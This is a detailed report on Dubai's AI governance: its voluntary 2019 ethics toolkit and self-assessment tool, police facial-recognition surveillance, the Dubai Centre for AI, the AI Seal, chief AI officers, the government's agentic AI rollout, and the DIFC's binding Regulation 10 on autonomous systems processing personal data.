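# Dubai's AI strategy: ethics guidelines, chief AI officers and the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence

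## How Dubai makes AI policy, and its 2019 ethics toolkit

Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has its own AI policy alongside the federal one. Since 2019 its government has published ethics guidelines for AI, opened a centre to expand the use of AI in the public sector, appointed chief AI officers, licensed driverless vehicles and tried to attract AI companies.

The federal constitution allows the emirate to do this. Article 3 makes each emirate sovereign over its own territory in every matter outside federal jurisdiction, according to the English text in the Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*. Articles 120 to 122 divide jurisdiction between the federation and the emirates, as the law firm Hadef & Partners explains in *United Arab Emirates Administrative Public Law*. The same people often hold office at both levels. Sheikh Mohammed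 bin Rashid Al Maktoum is Ruler of Dubai and also Vice President and Prime Minister of the UAE. His son Sheikh Hamdan is Crown Prince of Dubai, chairs the emirate's Executive Council and is a federal deputy prime minister.

Two bodies do most of Dubai's AI work. Digital Dubai, called Smart Dubai until a few years ago, runs the emirate's digital government and includes the Dubai Electronic Security Centre. The Dubai Future Foundation, which Sheikh Hamdan also chairs, runs the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence. The federal government has its own AI minister and AI office.

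The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a partial exception to this. It is a financial free zone with its own civil and commercial law, courts and data protection commissioner. A January 2004 constitutional amendment, reproduced by the ACE Project (2004), gave the federation the power to decide how such zones are created and how far federal rules apply in them. The DIFC's exemption from some federal rules allowed it to write its own binding rule on AI and personal data.

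### The principles and guidelines

Smart Dubai published its Ethical AI Toolkit in January 2019. The toolkit consists of principles, more detailed guidelines and a self-assessment tool. Smart Dubai's *Artificial Intelligence Principles & Ethics* page lists government entities, private companies and interested individuals as the toolkit's users. Smart Dubai (2019) says it consulted other departments while preparing the toolkit, including the Dubai Health Authority and the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA), as well as companies including Microsoft, IBM and Google.

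The principles fall into four groups. Song (2023), in *Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, a case study that a Digital Dubai author wrote for a United Nations smart-cities initiative, lists their contents:

| Group | Commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Ethics | AI systems should be fair, accountable, transparent, and as explainable as the technology allows |
| Security | AI systems should be safe, secure and under human control, and unable to hurt, destroy or deceive people autonomously |
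| Humanity | AI systems should have human values and benefit society; there should be a plan for increasingly intelligent AI |
| Inclusiveness | AI governance should be global and its benefits widely shared; AI systems should promote freedom and dignity and respect privacy |

The second commitment under Humanity goes well beyond city services and concerns, in Song's wording, "a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent". A survey of AI ethics frameworks, *Never trust, always verify* (2022), summarises the Humanity group with the terms AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) and superintelligence. The UAE Government's introductory guide to AI describes the Dubai principles as requiring alignment with human values "in both the long and short term". So Smart Dubai had at least listed long-term risk as a topic in 2019,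 but Song names nobody who should draw up a plan for this future and gives no date for one. A March 2019 Cities Today article on Smart Dubai's approach probably reflects the mood of the time. It briefly raises the worry about machines beyond human control but judges such technology still too far away.

Only the Ethics group has detailed guidelines. They address organisations that design, build or maintain an AI system (developers) and organisations that use one to make decisions or provide a service (operators). The federal AI office later produced its own edition with Smart Dubai's AI Lab, published as the UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022). *AI Ethics* states that developers should avoid training data that does not represent the people the system affects, and that an organisation should record which definition of fairness it has chosen and why. It holds the people who design, develop and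 deploy a system responsible for harm, never the system itself. Operators should give people a way to challenge significant decisions, and should check the system's decisions at least as strictly as they would check a human's.

Transparency and explainability concern what outsiders can find out, especially people affected by a decision. GCC LexAI's *Smart Dubai AI Ethics Principles and Guidelines*, an AI-written summary of the Dubai text, also lists traceability for significant decisions and a right to opt out of automated decisions "where appropriate".

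### One system, step by step

The self-assessment tool is the toolkit's most distinctive part, since it turns the guidelines into a form and a score. One of the first systems assessed was a Dubai Health Authority model that detects and quantifies deterioration in emergency-room patients. Smart Dubai (2020) reported the assessment but not the answers or the score. The instructions in its *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* make it possible to reconstruct how the assessment would have gone.

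The people who build or run the system give the answers. They start by describing it and classifying its decisions as non-significant, significant or critical. This classification determines which guidelines apply. The federal edition defines a significant decision as one that could have a real impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour, choices or legal position, or, in aggregate, on society. A critical decision has a very large impact or especially high stakes. A model that warns staff about a failing patient would probably count as critical.

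Next the team works through four parts, on fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. For each guideline it gives the system a performance level, ticks the mitigation measures it has taken and answers some questions. If it marks a guideline as not applicable, it has to explain why. For the emergency-room model, the team would consider under fairness whether the patient records used to build the model resemble the patients who come in, and under accountability what happens to someone whose decline the model misses.

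A note in the instructions describes the self-judged level, the mitigation measures and the answers as "not necessarily directly relevant". The wording is unclear, but it seems to mean that the three need not match. If so, a team could tick few measures and still give itself a high level.

The result is an overall ethics level, with any performance gaps highlighted. Guidelines that say "should" count more towards this level than those that say "should consider". After a poor result, the team is supposed to go back to the highlighted guidelines and try to build suitable measures into the system. Smart Dubai advises against going ahead with a system that falls below a certain level, but it does not audit or check the forms, and it describes the guidelines as "recommended instead of compulsory". The toolkit itself imposes no consequence on a team that goes ahead despite a poor result.

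Individual departments can set a minimum score. The Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) set one, and any project that scores below it gets a closer inspection, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*.

### What the usage figures measure

By February 2020, a year after the launch, Smart Dubai, which wrote the toolkit, counted 18 assessed use cases. Fifteen came from the RTA, which was the first government body to adopt the toolkit and had made it compulsory for all its AI systems. The other three were the emergency-room model, a school finder for the education authority and a risk engine that Dubai Customs uses on declarations. All three went through Smart Dubai's AI Lab, which applies the toolkit to every project it develops. None of the 18 came from a private company, although companies were one of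 the three intended groups of users.

Smart Dubai also reported 17,178 visits to the guidelines' web pages. This figure measures interest in the guidelines, but it doesn't distinguish a student reading them for an essay from a developer about to change a product.

The closest thing to evidence that the tool had an effect is the RTA's report that using it revealed ethical gaps its staff had missed. This is plausible, since checklists sometimes do that, but Smart Dubai did not describe any of the gaps or say whether the RTA closed them.

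DEWA's later figure looks more impressive: 13 use cases, with an average score of 89.95%. There are two problems with it. DEWA graded itself, and eight of the 13 systems deal with equipment and networks: solar forecasting, gas turbine control, leak detection and the like. There are not many ways for a turbine controller to treat a person unfairly, so a high score there shows little about how the guidelines perform where they matter most. (The list does also include customer chatbots and a system for detecting tampering, where fairness and explanation are live issues.)

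Evidence of an effect might include a count of systems that a department changed or cancelled after an assessment, error rates for different groups of people before and after, or an outside auditor's score next to the team's own. The announcements contain none of these.

### The argument over voluntary guidance

Smart Dubai left out enforcement on purpose. At the launch its director general, Aisha bin Bishr, argued that governments and companies agreed that AI needed regulation, but that the field was "not yet mature enough to devise fixed rules to govern it". Organisations needed guidance in the meantime, and regulators needed practice in overseeing AI without stifling it. Smart Dubai also said that without common guidelines every company would invent its own ethics, and that uncertainty about future rules could itself hold back research. By 2020 it was describing the guidelines as a possible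 blueprint for later laws.

Collinge (2019), an adviser to Smart Dubai, added that national and international bodies are far from the places where people build and use AI, whereas a city can watch its own systems, collect the self-assessments and improve the guidance. He also raised the main objection, that ethical principles are "too broad to be meaningful" and that governments would do better to train officials in good judgement. He replied, "We do not necessarily disagree with this point of view," and thought it possible that Dubai would have moved on to other instruments within three years.

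The toolkit was meant to be a way of learning, and the AI Ethics Advisory Board was responsible for that learning. Smart Dubai (2019) lists 12 members at the board's first meeting in March 2019. They came from government departments, a government school, IBM, Microsoft, Google, a law firm and an OECD expert group. None is listed as belonging to a rights or consumer organisation. The board could advise but had no power to stop a project.

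Smart Dubai did find a weakness in the toolkit, whose tool could raise "red flags" about a system but gave developers little help in fixing them. In its *Ethical AI Toolkit Request for Information* (2020), the office asked for software that would help, and it received 18 proposals. Zawya's *Smart Dubai's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Advisory Board convenes for its 2nd meeting* (2020) reports that at the August 2020 meeting, board members heard a presentation on AI audits and planned a survey of government and business to inform possible regulation.

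The objection has lasted longer than the argument from immaturity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why the Middle East may Have an Early-Mover Advantage in Ethical AI*, a broadly favourable article, quotes the view that most guardrails in the region "remain high-level principles rather than enforceable regulations". The toolkit's first year supports this view, since assessments resulted more from an order by the RTA's management than from publication of the guidelines.

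### Police cameras as a test

Voluntary principles are harder to keep when they limit what an organisation wants to do, as they may in police surveillance. It is fair to judge the toolkit by this case because Smart Dubai listed Dubai Police in 2020 among the bodies that had formally adopted the self-assessment tool. Khaled AlRazooqi, the head of the force's AI department, also sat on the ethics board.

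The system, called Oyoon (Arabic for "eyes"), applies facial recognition and behaviour analysis to camera feeds to identify suspects and track vehicles, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* page. In 2018, AI-equipped CCTV with more than 5,000 cameras helped the police arrest 319 wanted suspects. Human Rights Watch's *UAE Mass Surveillance Threatens Rights, COP28 Outcome* (2023) describes a network linked to databases of face photos, with over 300,000 cameras by the ruler's own account. According to Deccan Herald's *AI, brain scans and cameras*, the system can identify passers-by. It was still in use when the Oxford institute published its *UAE AI Justice Atlas* in March 2026.

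The police defend AI by pointing to its results. AlRazooqi has argued that it prevents crime and strengthens public trust in the force, in remarks published by the Dubai Media Office. The arrests are a real benefit if the suspects were the right people, but the arrest figure comes without the number of false matches, which a fairness assessment would need.

Oyoon does badly on transparency when judged by the 2019 principles. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* describes feeds from partner malls and hotel chains, and says the Emirati authorities disclose little about how they collect and store such data. The rights group ECDHR, in *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, objects that residents cannot opt out and that the criteria for labelling someone "suspicious" are opaque. It also attributes hundreds of arrests to that label, which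 should not be confused with the Oxford figure for people the police already wanted. Human Rights Watch says that facial recognition in public spaces violates international human rights standards and that surveillance has led UAE residents to censor themselves. Sarah Aoun, a digital rights technologist, told BuzzFeed News that in a place with little freedom of expression AI helps those in power to "reinforce their control over the population".

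These critics have no access to the system, so they cannot show how often it errs. They also cannot show what the police would have done without the toolkit. But the toolkit probably did little to restrain them, because its self-assessment has no part for the Inclusiveness group, which covers privacy, freedom and dignity. A police team could therefore complete all four parts without scoring the system on the commitments that Oyoon strains most. None of the 18 assessments that Smart Dubai reported in 2020 was of a police system.

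The federal edition comes close to the problem with its example of a border camera that mistakes a tic of a person with Tourette syndrome for suspicious behaviour. It recommends external audits for critical decisions, but that too is only advice. An earlier edition of the *UAE AI Justice Atlas*, from the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, found only general, non-binding guidelines on AI in the justice system, alongside the ordinary rules of evidence and criminal procedure. In this case, the objection to principles without enforcement looks right.

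### From guidelines to government policy

The toolkit's clearest influence has been on federal guidance. The 2022 federal edition keeps Dubai's four ethical principles and adds robustness and safety, human-centred design, sustainability, and privacy. Privacy gained its own guidelines, but planning for increasingly intelligent AI is not among the eight headings. The text is non-binding and applies only to systems that make or inform significant decisions. The UAE AI Office's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* repeats the Dubai instructions almost word for word, including the statement that nobody will audit the results. In 2024 the UAE cabinet added a non-binding charter of 12 principles. The director of the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence promised that the emirate would abide by it, as Zawya reported in *Dubai leads the charge in AI ethics and data governance*.

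Two later Dubai policies sound firmer. Aletihad's *Dubai AI security policy launched* (2024) reports that the Dubai Electronic Security Centre launched an AI Security Policy in September 2024 to build confidence in AI and reduce security risks. The policy covers data integrity, critical infrastructure and ethical use, and Digital Watch's *Dubai to introduce AI security policy* describes its contents as guidelines and best practices. The centre's separate Information Security Regulation sets required security controls for all Dubai government entities, according to ME News' *Dubai Electronic Security Center, part of Digital Dubai, to launch Information Security*. The public accounts don't make clear whether the AI policy is also mandatory.

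In April 2025 Digital Dubai followed with an AI Policy for Government Entities. The policy sets a single governance framework for AI in all the emirate's departments, and its principles include explainability and human-centricity, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025). This is a real change of scope from the 2019 toolkit, which each department could choose to use or ignore. The announcement names no specific duty, deadline, reporting requirement or penalty, so it is harder to tell what a department must now do. A year later Digital Dubai began training chief AI officers to carry out the policy, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI to build an AI-ready government workforce*.

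The most concrete requirement so far applies to government purchasing. In October 2025 the emirate's finance department called on government entities to hire AI suppliers that hold the Dubai AI Seal, a certificate from the Dubai Future Foundation. An official spoke of "requiring" the seal in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance calls on government entities to contract AI-certified suppliers*. The seal certifies companies, so a certified supplier can still sell a department a system that nobody has assessed for fairness.

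## The Dubai Centre for AI, the 2024 blueprint and chief AI officers

Sheikh Hamdan launched the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) in June 2023. The centre does much of the work of bringing AI into the emirate's government departments, and it also awards the Dubai AI Seal. The Dubai Future Foundation, Digital Dubai, DEWA and the Dubai Media Council carry out its plans.

The centre's first goals were to train 1,000 government employees in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), start dozens of pilot projects and support more than 20 startups, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence*. It was also responsible for developing legislation and studying the ethical and social effects of generative AI.

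In its first year the centre worked almost entirely on adoption. The projects listed in the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *DCAI Impact Report* are taskforces, an accelerator, a chatbot, competitions, training and events. None is a draft law or a study of social effects, although the centre's AI Retreat in June 2024 led to the government AI policy of 2025. The taskforces came first, and Dubai Media Office reported that about 30 departments each formed one to support the centre's projects. The taskforces had 202 members in total.

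### From a problem to a pilot

DCAI's accelerator helps young companies grow and introduces them to government departments. A department submits a use case, meaning a task it thinks AI could do, such as deciding where ambulances should wait. Companies apply, and a committee that includes AI specialists evaluates their projects. The selected companies then work with the department for eight weeks to develop a prototype.

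In the first round, in autumn 2023, 615 startups from 55 countries applied and 30 won a place, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Centre for AI’s Accelerator Programs attract 615 startups from 55 countries*. DCAI planned a second round for the last quarter of 2024, but that round did not end until December 2025. The second round's figures come from Dubai Media Office's *Second Edition of the DCAI Accelerator Program*.

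| | First round (2023) | Second round (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 615 | Over 1,300 |
| Government entities | 30 | 20 |
| Use cases | 104 | 105 |
| Taken forward | 72 approved pilots | 15 use cases for further development |

The figures in the last row may not be directly comparable. Still, the fall from 72 to 15 probably means that the centre became more selective. It had good reason to, because in the first round 28 companies produced 72 pilots in eight weeks, more than two and a half each, which left little time to test any of them on real users.

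### How many pilots became services

DCAI's report does not give the number of pilots that became working services. It links the pilots to one product, DubaiAI, a chatbot that answers questions about the city and its services. The centre launched the eight-week accelerator in September 2023 and the chatbot on 11 October, and it dates the launch of the 72 pilots to November. The chatbot may have drawn on early ideas from the programme, but it launched before the results were available.

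The second round also ended without a count of deployed services. The prototypes in Dubai Media Office's *DCAI showcases new wave of AI solutions transforming government services* include assistants for call-centre staff, an agent for customer complaints, a sports itinerary generator and a symptom checker for patients. A bad symptom checker could keep a sick person at home, a far more serious risk than a bad itinerary, but the announcement gives no test results for either tool. Companies keep all their intellectual property, so a department that likes its prototype presumably still has to buy it.

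The best figure for live systems dates from November 2026, when Digital Dubai counted more than 90 AI applications running in 20 government entities, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دبي الرقمية تكشف عن تشغيل أكثر من 90 تطبيقاً للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The figure comes from the second edition of the Dubai State of AI Report, and Digital Dubai presented it as evidence of a move from limited trials to real use. The count doesn't show how many of the applications began in the accelerator.

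It is also hard to reconcile with earlier counts. Dubai Media Office reported that the first edition, in April 2025, covered more than 100 use cases, some of them still in development. In April 2026 Digital Dubai counted more than 100 AI systems within its own organisation, according to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI Integration Matrix Framework to accelerate AI adoption*. That is more than the later figure for 20 entities together, so the two counts presumably use different definitions of a system.

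The one figure for DCAI's results comes from Al Bayan's *حمدان بن محمد* (2026), which reports that the centre had helped to save more than 108,000 working hours by June 2026. At 1,800 hours per employee a year, that equals a year's work by 60 full-time employees. Al Bayan does not explain how the hours were calculated or over what period, so they could have been saved in one year or in three.

### The Dubai AI Seal

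DCAI introduced the seal in early 2025, partly to protect buyers from "AI washing", in which companies market ordinary software as AI. Any company licensed to operate in Dubai can apply for free if it sells AI products or services. The centre's staff classify the company's activities. A successful applicant receives a serial number, which buyers can check online, and one of six tiers: E, D, C, B, A or S.

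The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025) page defines the seal's tiers by a company's economic contribution to Dubai. The criteria reported by Dubai Media Office are a company's activities and services, its number of AI specialists, its current and future projects, and its partnerships. Tier S is therefore not a mark of quality or safety. None of the criteria concerns how accurate, secure or fair a product is, so a large supplier with an unreliable system could outrank a small one that built its system carefully.

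Even so, some holders have presented the seal as proof of ethics. The chief executive of InnovaSense called it "the gold standard for ethical and human-centric AI" in Dubai Media Office's *'Dubai AI Seal’ Sets Industry Standard for Trusted AI*. By May 2025, 325 companies had applied. IBM and the telecoms group e& were among the first in Tier S.

Accounts differ on whether government contracts depend on the seal. At the launch, Gulf News' *‘AI Seal’ now mandatory for UAE, Dubai government partnerships* reported that companies seeking such work "must be AI Seal certified". A few months later, Gulf News' *UAE goes AI* described the seal as "not currently mandatory". When the finance department called on departments to use certified suppliers in October 2025, it also told them to inform AI suppliers of the requirement.

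The department cited a 2020 law under which government suppliers must have a UAE licence and registration. That law is more than four years older than the seal, so it almost certainly does not require one. In practice, an AI company without the seal will probably lose government work. It is less clear whether a government department that hires such a company breaks a binding rule.

The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025) reports the views of Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. He supported Dubai's attempt to bring order to a noisy market but warned that certification could become "a box-ticking exercise". That risk is real, and even a careful check covers only the company, not its products.

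### The blueprint and its targets

Sheikh Hamdan launched the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence in April 2024 and promised to review and update it every year. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the measures in the first phase: a chief AI officer in every government entity, an incubator for AI and Web3 (blockchain-based) companies, an AI Week in schools and universities, a commercial licence for AI companies, and land for data centres. A government can take all of these steps on its own, and outsiders can check fairly easily whether it has.

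The economic targets are much harder to check. The blueprint is meant to help add AED 100 billion (about $27 billion) a year to Dubai's economy and raise productivity by 50%. Both targets come from the Dubai Economic Agenda (D33), a ten-year plan for the whole economy. Under D33, the AED 100 billion is supposed to come from digital transformation in general, and the productivity gain from innovation and digital tools of all kinds. A new payment system would presumably count towards the targets even if it used no AI.

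Neither the launch announcement nor the UAE Government (2026) page on the blueprint specifies the baseline year for the 50% target or whether productivity means output per worker or per hour. Neither explains how to separate the effect of AI from other changes in a fast-growing city, so Dubai could meet both targets without anyone learning whether the blueprint had helped.

Gulf News' *How Dubai is using AI to transform public services* gives an estimate, again without a method, that AI could contribute more than AED 235 billion to Dubai's economy by 2030. It also lists a DCAI target of raising government productivity by 20%. This target would be easier to test because it concerns the government's own employees, but the article gives no result.

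### Chief AI officers

Sheikh Hamdan approved the first 22 chief AI officers in June 2024. DCAI was responsible for assessing the candidates. The officers work in government bodies including Dubai Police, the Public Prosecution, the Dubai Health Authority and the Protocol Department, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed appoints 22 Chief AI Officers across government entities* (2024).

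In the latest count, chief AI officers from 27 entities had held talks with DCAI by October 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves new AI initiatives to fast-track Dubai’s digital transformation* (2025). How close this comes to the promised chief AI officer in every entity depends on what counts as an entity. DCAI's programmes involve 33 entities, but the government's shared resource-planning system serves 85.

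The officers have broad official duties to "spearhead specialised plans and programmes" in AI and advanced technology. The announcements don't mention a budget, a power to stop projects or a duty to report failures, and they don't specify whom an officer answers to inside the department. Zawya reported that Khalfan Belhoul, chief executive of the Dubai Future Foundation, has described the appointments as an initiative that DCAI oversees. That probably gives the centre influence over the officers, but it doesn't necessarily mean they report to it.

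The evidence suggests that the chief AI officers' job has mostly been to promote AI rather than control its risks. DCAI credits the officers with more than 100 ideas for government services, and their talks with the centre led to the Dubai AI Acceleration Taskforce, which is supposed to coordinate departments and speed up decisions. Ali Al Khajah, Digital Dubai's chief AI officer, told Gulf News that "the primary driver is impact" when his organisation chooses projects, by which he meant saving money and time and, above all, making residents and visitors happy. Risk control became part of the job later, when Digital Dubai began training the officers to carry out the 2025 AI policy.

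Giving both tasks to one person can make sense. An officer who knows a department's systems well may spot a bad project early, and has good reason to, since a public failure would set back the rest of the programme. But the two tasks will sometimes conflict. If superiors judge an officer by the number of new services, delaying a service for another month of testing counts against them. A power to refuse a project, or a separate official to review it, would help, but neither appears in the public descriptions.

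A smaller worry is that Google, which sells cloud services, is helping to train officers who may later have to compare its products with a rival's. In 2025 the foundation and Google Cloud announced a programme that gives the officers access to Google's AI tools and teaching, which is a quick way for them to learn.

They have a lot of work to do on risk. A study by the foundation and IBM, reported by Dubai Media Office, found that only 13% of organisations in the UAE apply comprehensive AI governance to all their AI projects, although that figure isn't specific to Dubai's departments. Coordination is also unfinished, as Digital Dubai warned nearly two years after the first appointments that departments' AI efforts "may remain fragmented".

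### The move to AI agents

Many early projects were tools such as chatbots and translators. In 2026 Dubai's government turned to AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps using other software. The federal government similarly aims to use agentic AI across half of its sectors and services within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*.

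Dubai's programme for companies came first, in May 2026, when Sheikh Hamdan gave the private sector two years to shift to agentic AI. Dubai Chambers, which represents the emirate's businesses, is responsible for setting up training, incubators and funds, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai’s private sector*. The detailed plan, which followed in June, aims to produce 100 specialised AI assistants, support the founding of 50 agentic AI companies and "empower" 295,000 existing ones, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan approves new digital economy initiatives*.

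To reach 295,000 companies in two years, the programme would have to empower about 400 a day. This seems feasible only if "empower" means something modest, such as giving a company access to an assistant. Counting the companies that still use one after six months would be more informative.

In October DCAI opened a new accelerator for agentic government services. It involves 33 entities and will assess more than 300 use cases, about three times as many as either earlier round, according to Al Bayan's *«دبي للمستقبل» تطوّر الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Departments will work with companies that hold the AI Seal. The Dubai Electronic Security Centre is a partner, and its chief executive, Yousuf Al Shaibani, said security had to be part of every stage from planning to operation.

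On 18 November 2026 Sheikh Hamdan approved the City AI Agent, the most ambitious project so far. Saseendran's *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* describes a single service in which agents work out what a person needs, carry out tasks and coordinate procedures between departments. Someone opening a restaurant, for example, might make one request instead of dealing with several offices. The project had been approved but not yet launched to the public, despite the article's headline.

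The system he did launch that day is for internal government work. Its 93 agents handle human resources, finance and procurement in the resource-planning system that the 85 entities share.

### What the savings forecast assumes

The government expects the 93 agents to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year, save over 812,000 working hours and cut costs by more than AED 151 million (about $41 million). It has not published the method behind these forecasts.

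The hours come to 48.7 million minutes, or about 1.4 minutes per task, which is plausible for a job like checking a leave request against an employee's remaining days. The total equals the work of about 450 full-time employees, or five per entity, which does not seem unreasonable either.

The forecast saving is the sum of a very large number of very small savings, so a little extra work per task can cancel it. If employees checked one task in ten and took five minutes each time, the checks would use up 283,000 hours a year, more than a third of the saving. If 1% of tasks also went wrong and each took an hour to put right, that would take another 340,000 hours, and over three-quarters of the saving would be gone. These rates are invented and aren't evidence about the real agents, and the forecast may already allow for checking. But the example shows how much the saving depends on error rates,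 which the government hasn't published.

The money works out at AED 186 for each hour saved, or about AED 335,000 for a 1,800-hour year. If this is the cost of employees' time, it lowers the budget only if the government employs fewer people or avoids hiring more. Otherwise employees use the time for something else, which may well be worthwhile but doesn't cut costs.

An audit would therefore have to measure how long the tasks took before the agents were introduced and how long they take now, including checks and corrections. It would also need the cost of building and running the agents, and a record of what employees did with the time saved. Introducing the agents in some departments before others would give the auditors a comparison group. The government may soon have some of the data, since The National's *Dubai government to use AI and data to monitor efficiency of employees* (2026)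 describes a new system for assessing productivity in 32 government entities.

If one of these agents makes a mistake, an employee could lose part of their salary or a company could lose a contract. The published account of the launch leaves out which actions need a person's approval, how often the agents made errors in testing, and how an employee or supplier can appeal. The City AI Agent will raise the same questions for residents. If agents from several departments handle a request and it is refused, the applicant will also have to find out which department refused it and why. The 2022 federal guidelines recommend a way to challenge significant decisions, but departments do not have to follow the guidelines.

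## Binding rules for personal data and driverless taxis

Dubai regulates AI by law in two areas, personal data and driverless vehicles. The personal data rule, Regulation 10, applies only in the Dubai International Financial Centre, the emirate's financial free zone. The driverless vehicle law of 2023 applies across the emirate and puts the Roads and Transport Authority in charge of licensing.

### Whom Regulation 10 covers

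Regulation 10 took effect on 1 September 2023 as part of the DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), which set out detailed rules under the centre's 2020 data protection law. The regulation was among the first pieces of AI legislation in the Middle East, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023).

The rule applies to anyone subject to the data protection law. A proposed amendment would have extended that law to any company that offers goods or services to people in the DIFC or monitors their behaviour there, much as EU law does. The DIFC did not adopt it, as Hadef & Partners' *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* explains. A bank elsewhere in Dubai is therefore not covered merely because some of its customers work in the DIFC. But the law can apply to some outside companies for what they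 do there. Hadef & Partners cite a 2024 DIFC court decision about the ride-hailing company Careem and its pick-up and drop-off points in the DIFC.

Within the centre, 52% of firms used AI by August 2026, up from 33% in 2024, according to ANI's *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026). Regulation 10 affects only firms whose AI handles personal data.

The rule covers any machine-based "System" that works with some autonomy, processes personal data and produces output from it. The DIFC's guidance excludes software that people control deterministically, such as a fixed formula in a spreadsheet. Under the guidance, if a system looks or behaves like an identifiable person, even by accident, using it counts as processing that person's data. A company could therefore come under data protection law if its synthetic voice happens to resemble a real actor's.

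The deployer is the company that benefits from a system or directs its use, and the operator is a supplier that runs or supervises the system on the deployer's behalf. Data protection law normally gives the main responsibility to a "controller", the person who decides why data are processed, but a system that sets some of its own purposes may not have one. The DIFC therefore treats the deployer as the controller. Its guidance compares the system to an employee, whose employer is responsible for what the employee does.

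### Notices, design principles and high-risk uses

A website or app that uses such a system must show people a clear notice on first use. The notice must explain the purposes for which the system processes personal data, any limits on the new purposes it can set, what output it produces, how the company uses that output, and the effect on people's legal rights.

The notice must name the codes or principles behind the system's design, and the DIFC mentions those of the Dubai Digital Authority (Digital Dubai) as an option. These presumably include the 2019 ethics principles in the voluntary toolkit. A company that cites them has a legal reason to follow them, because the commissioner may treat a misleading claim of adherence as a deceptive practice.

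Companies must also keep a register of how they use these systems. If affected people ask, companies must give them evidence that the system seeks human intervention when its processing may be discriminatory, along with an assessment of the risk of bias. Companies can redact trade secrets, but the commissioner can demand the unredacted version.

Every system that may affect people must be designed to be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable. This requirement is about as general as the 2019 toolkit. The rule on purposes is more exact, allowing a system to set new purposes only on principles, and within limits, that people have defined.

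Regulation 10 sets stricter conditions for some commercial systems that carry out high-risk processing. *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), a guide from the compliance software company Vanta, lists the law's four tests for such processing. The stricter conditions apply only under the test for new or different technology. A system meets this test if its technology materially increases the risks to people's security or rights, or makes those rights harder to exercise. Such a system must meet the commissioner's audit and certification requirements, and may process data only for purposes that people have defined or approved. The company must also appoint an autonomous systems officer, whose status and tasks are similar to those of a data protection officer.

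The rule also prohibits high-risk use until the commissioner has set the certification requirements, so on paper such use was unlawful in the DIFC from September 2023 until then. In July 2024 an advisory committee was still working on the certification process and the officer's "job description", according to the DIFC's entry in the Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024). Since a third of DIFC firms used AI that year, some were probably breaking the rule. The DIFC later published a certification framework, which Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC* describes.

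### How the rule would apply to a lender

If a lender in the DIFC buys an AI model to screen loan applicants, the lender is the deployer. Waystone's guide treats an outside vendor as the operator, but under the DIFC's definition the vendor is an operator only if it also runs or supervises the model. If the lender runs the model itself, it has to produce the notice and the evidence without an operator's help.

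Before using the model, the lender must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Malik gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use, so the lender will probably also need a certificate and an autonomous systems officer. A second high-risk model would need its own certificate.

When an applicant opens the lender's app, a notice explains that a model will score the application and what happens if the score is low. If the lender refuses the loan, the applicant can ask for the bias assessment and for evidence of how the model refers cases to a person. The applicant can also complain to the commissioner, who can mediate and then order the lender to take or stop an action.

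However, the applicant may not be able to insist on a human decision. DIFC law lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing, but Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A lender could argue that screening is necessary for a loan contract, or ask for consent on the application form.

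Regulation 10 also doesn't specify how large a gap in the lender's approval rates between, say, men and women would be unfair. The certification requirements could set such a limit. Without one, a certificate would mainly show that the lender has the right documents and procedures.

### Enforcement so far

Full enforcement began in January 2026, according to Malik, more than two years after the rule took effect. In *AI Regulation In The DIFC*, an article from the law firm Mayer Brown that month, Taha (2026) still expected further guidance on certifying high-risk systems.

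The DIFC's Data Protection Law lists fines of $10,000 to $100,000 for specific breaches, according to Khan and Khan (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*. In July 2025 the DIFC raised the maximum fine for skipping a required impact assessment from $20,000 to $50,000, as Baker McKenzie's *DIFC updates Data Protection Law* reports. The same amendments gave people the right to claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the law or the regulations, according to Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*. A large bank could easily afford the fines. Claims from hundreds of applicants wrongly refused by its AI model might cost it more, and so might an order to stop using the model.

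Neither Malik's guide, dated September 2026, nor the law firms' articles mention any fine or judgment under Regulation 10. Some fines may have gone unpublished, because the DIFC's standard notice of a fine states that the commissioner "may publish details" if the company does not object.

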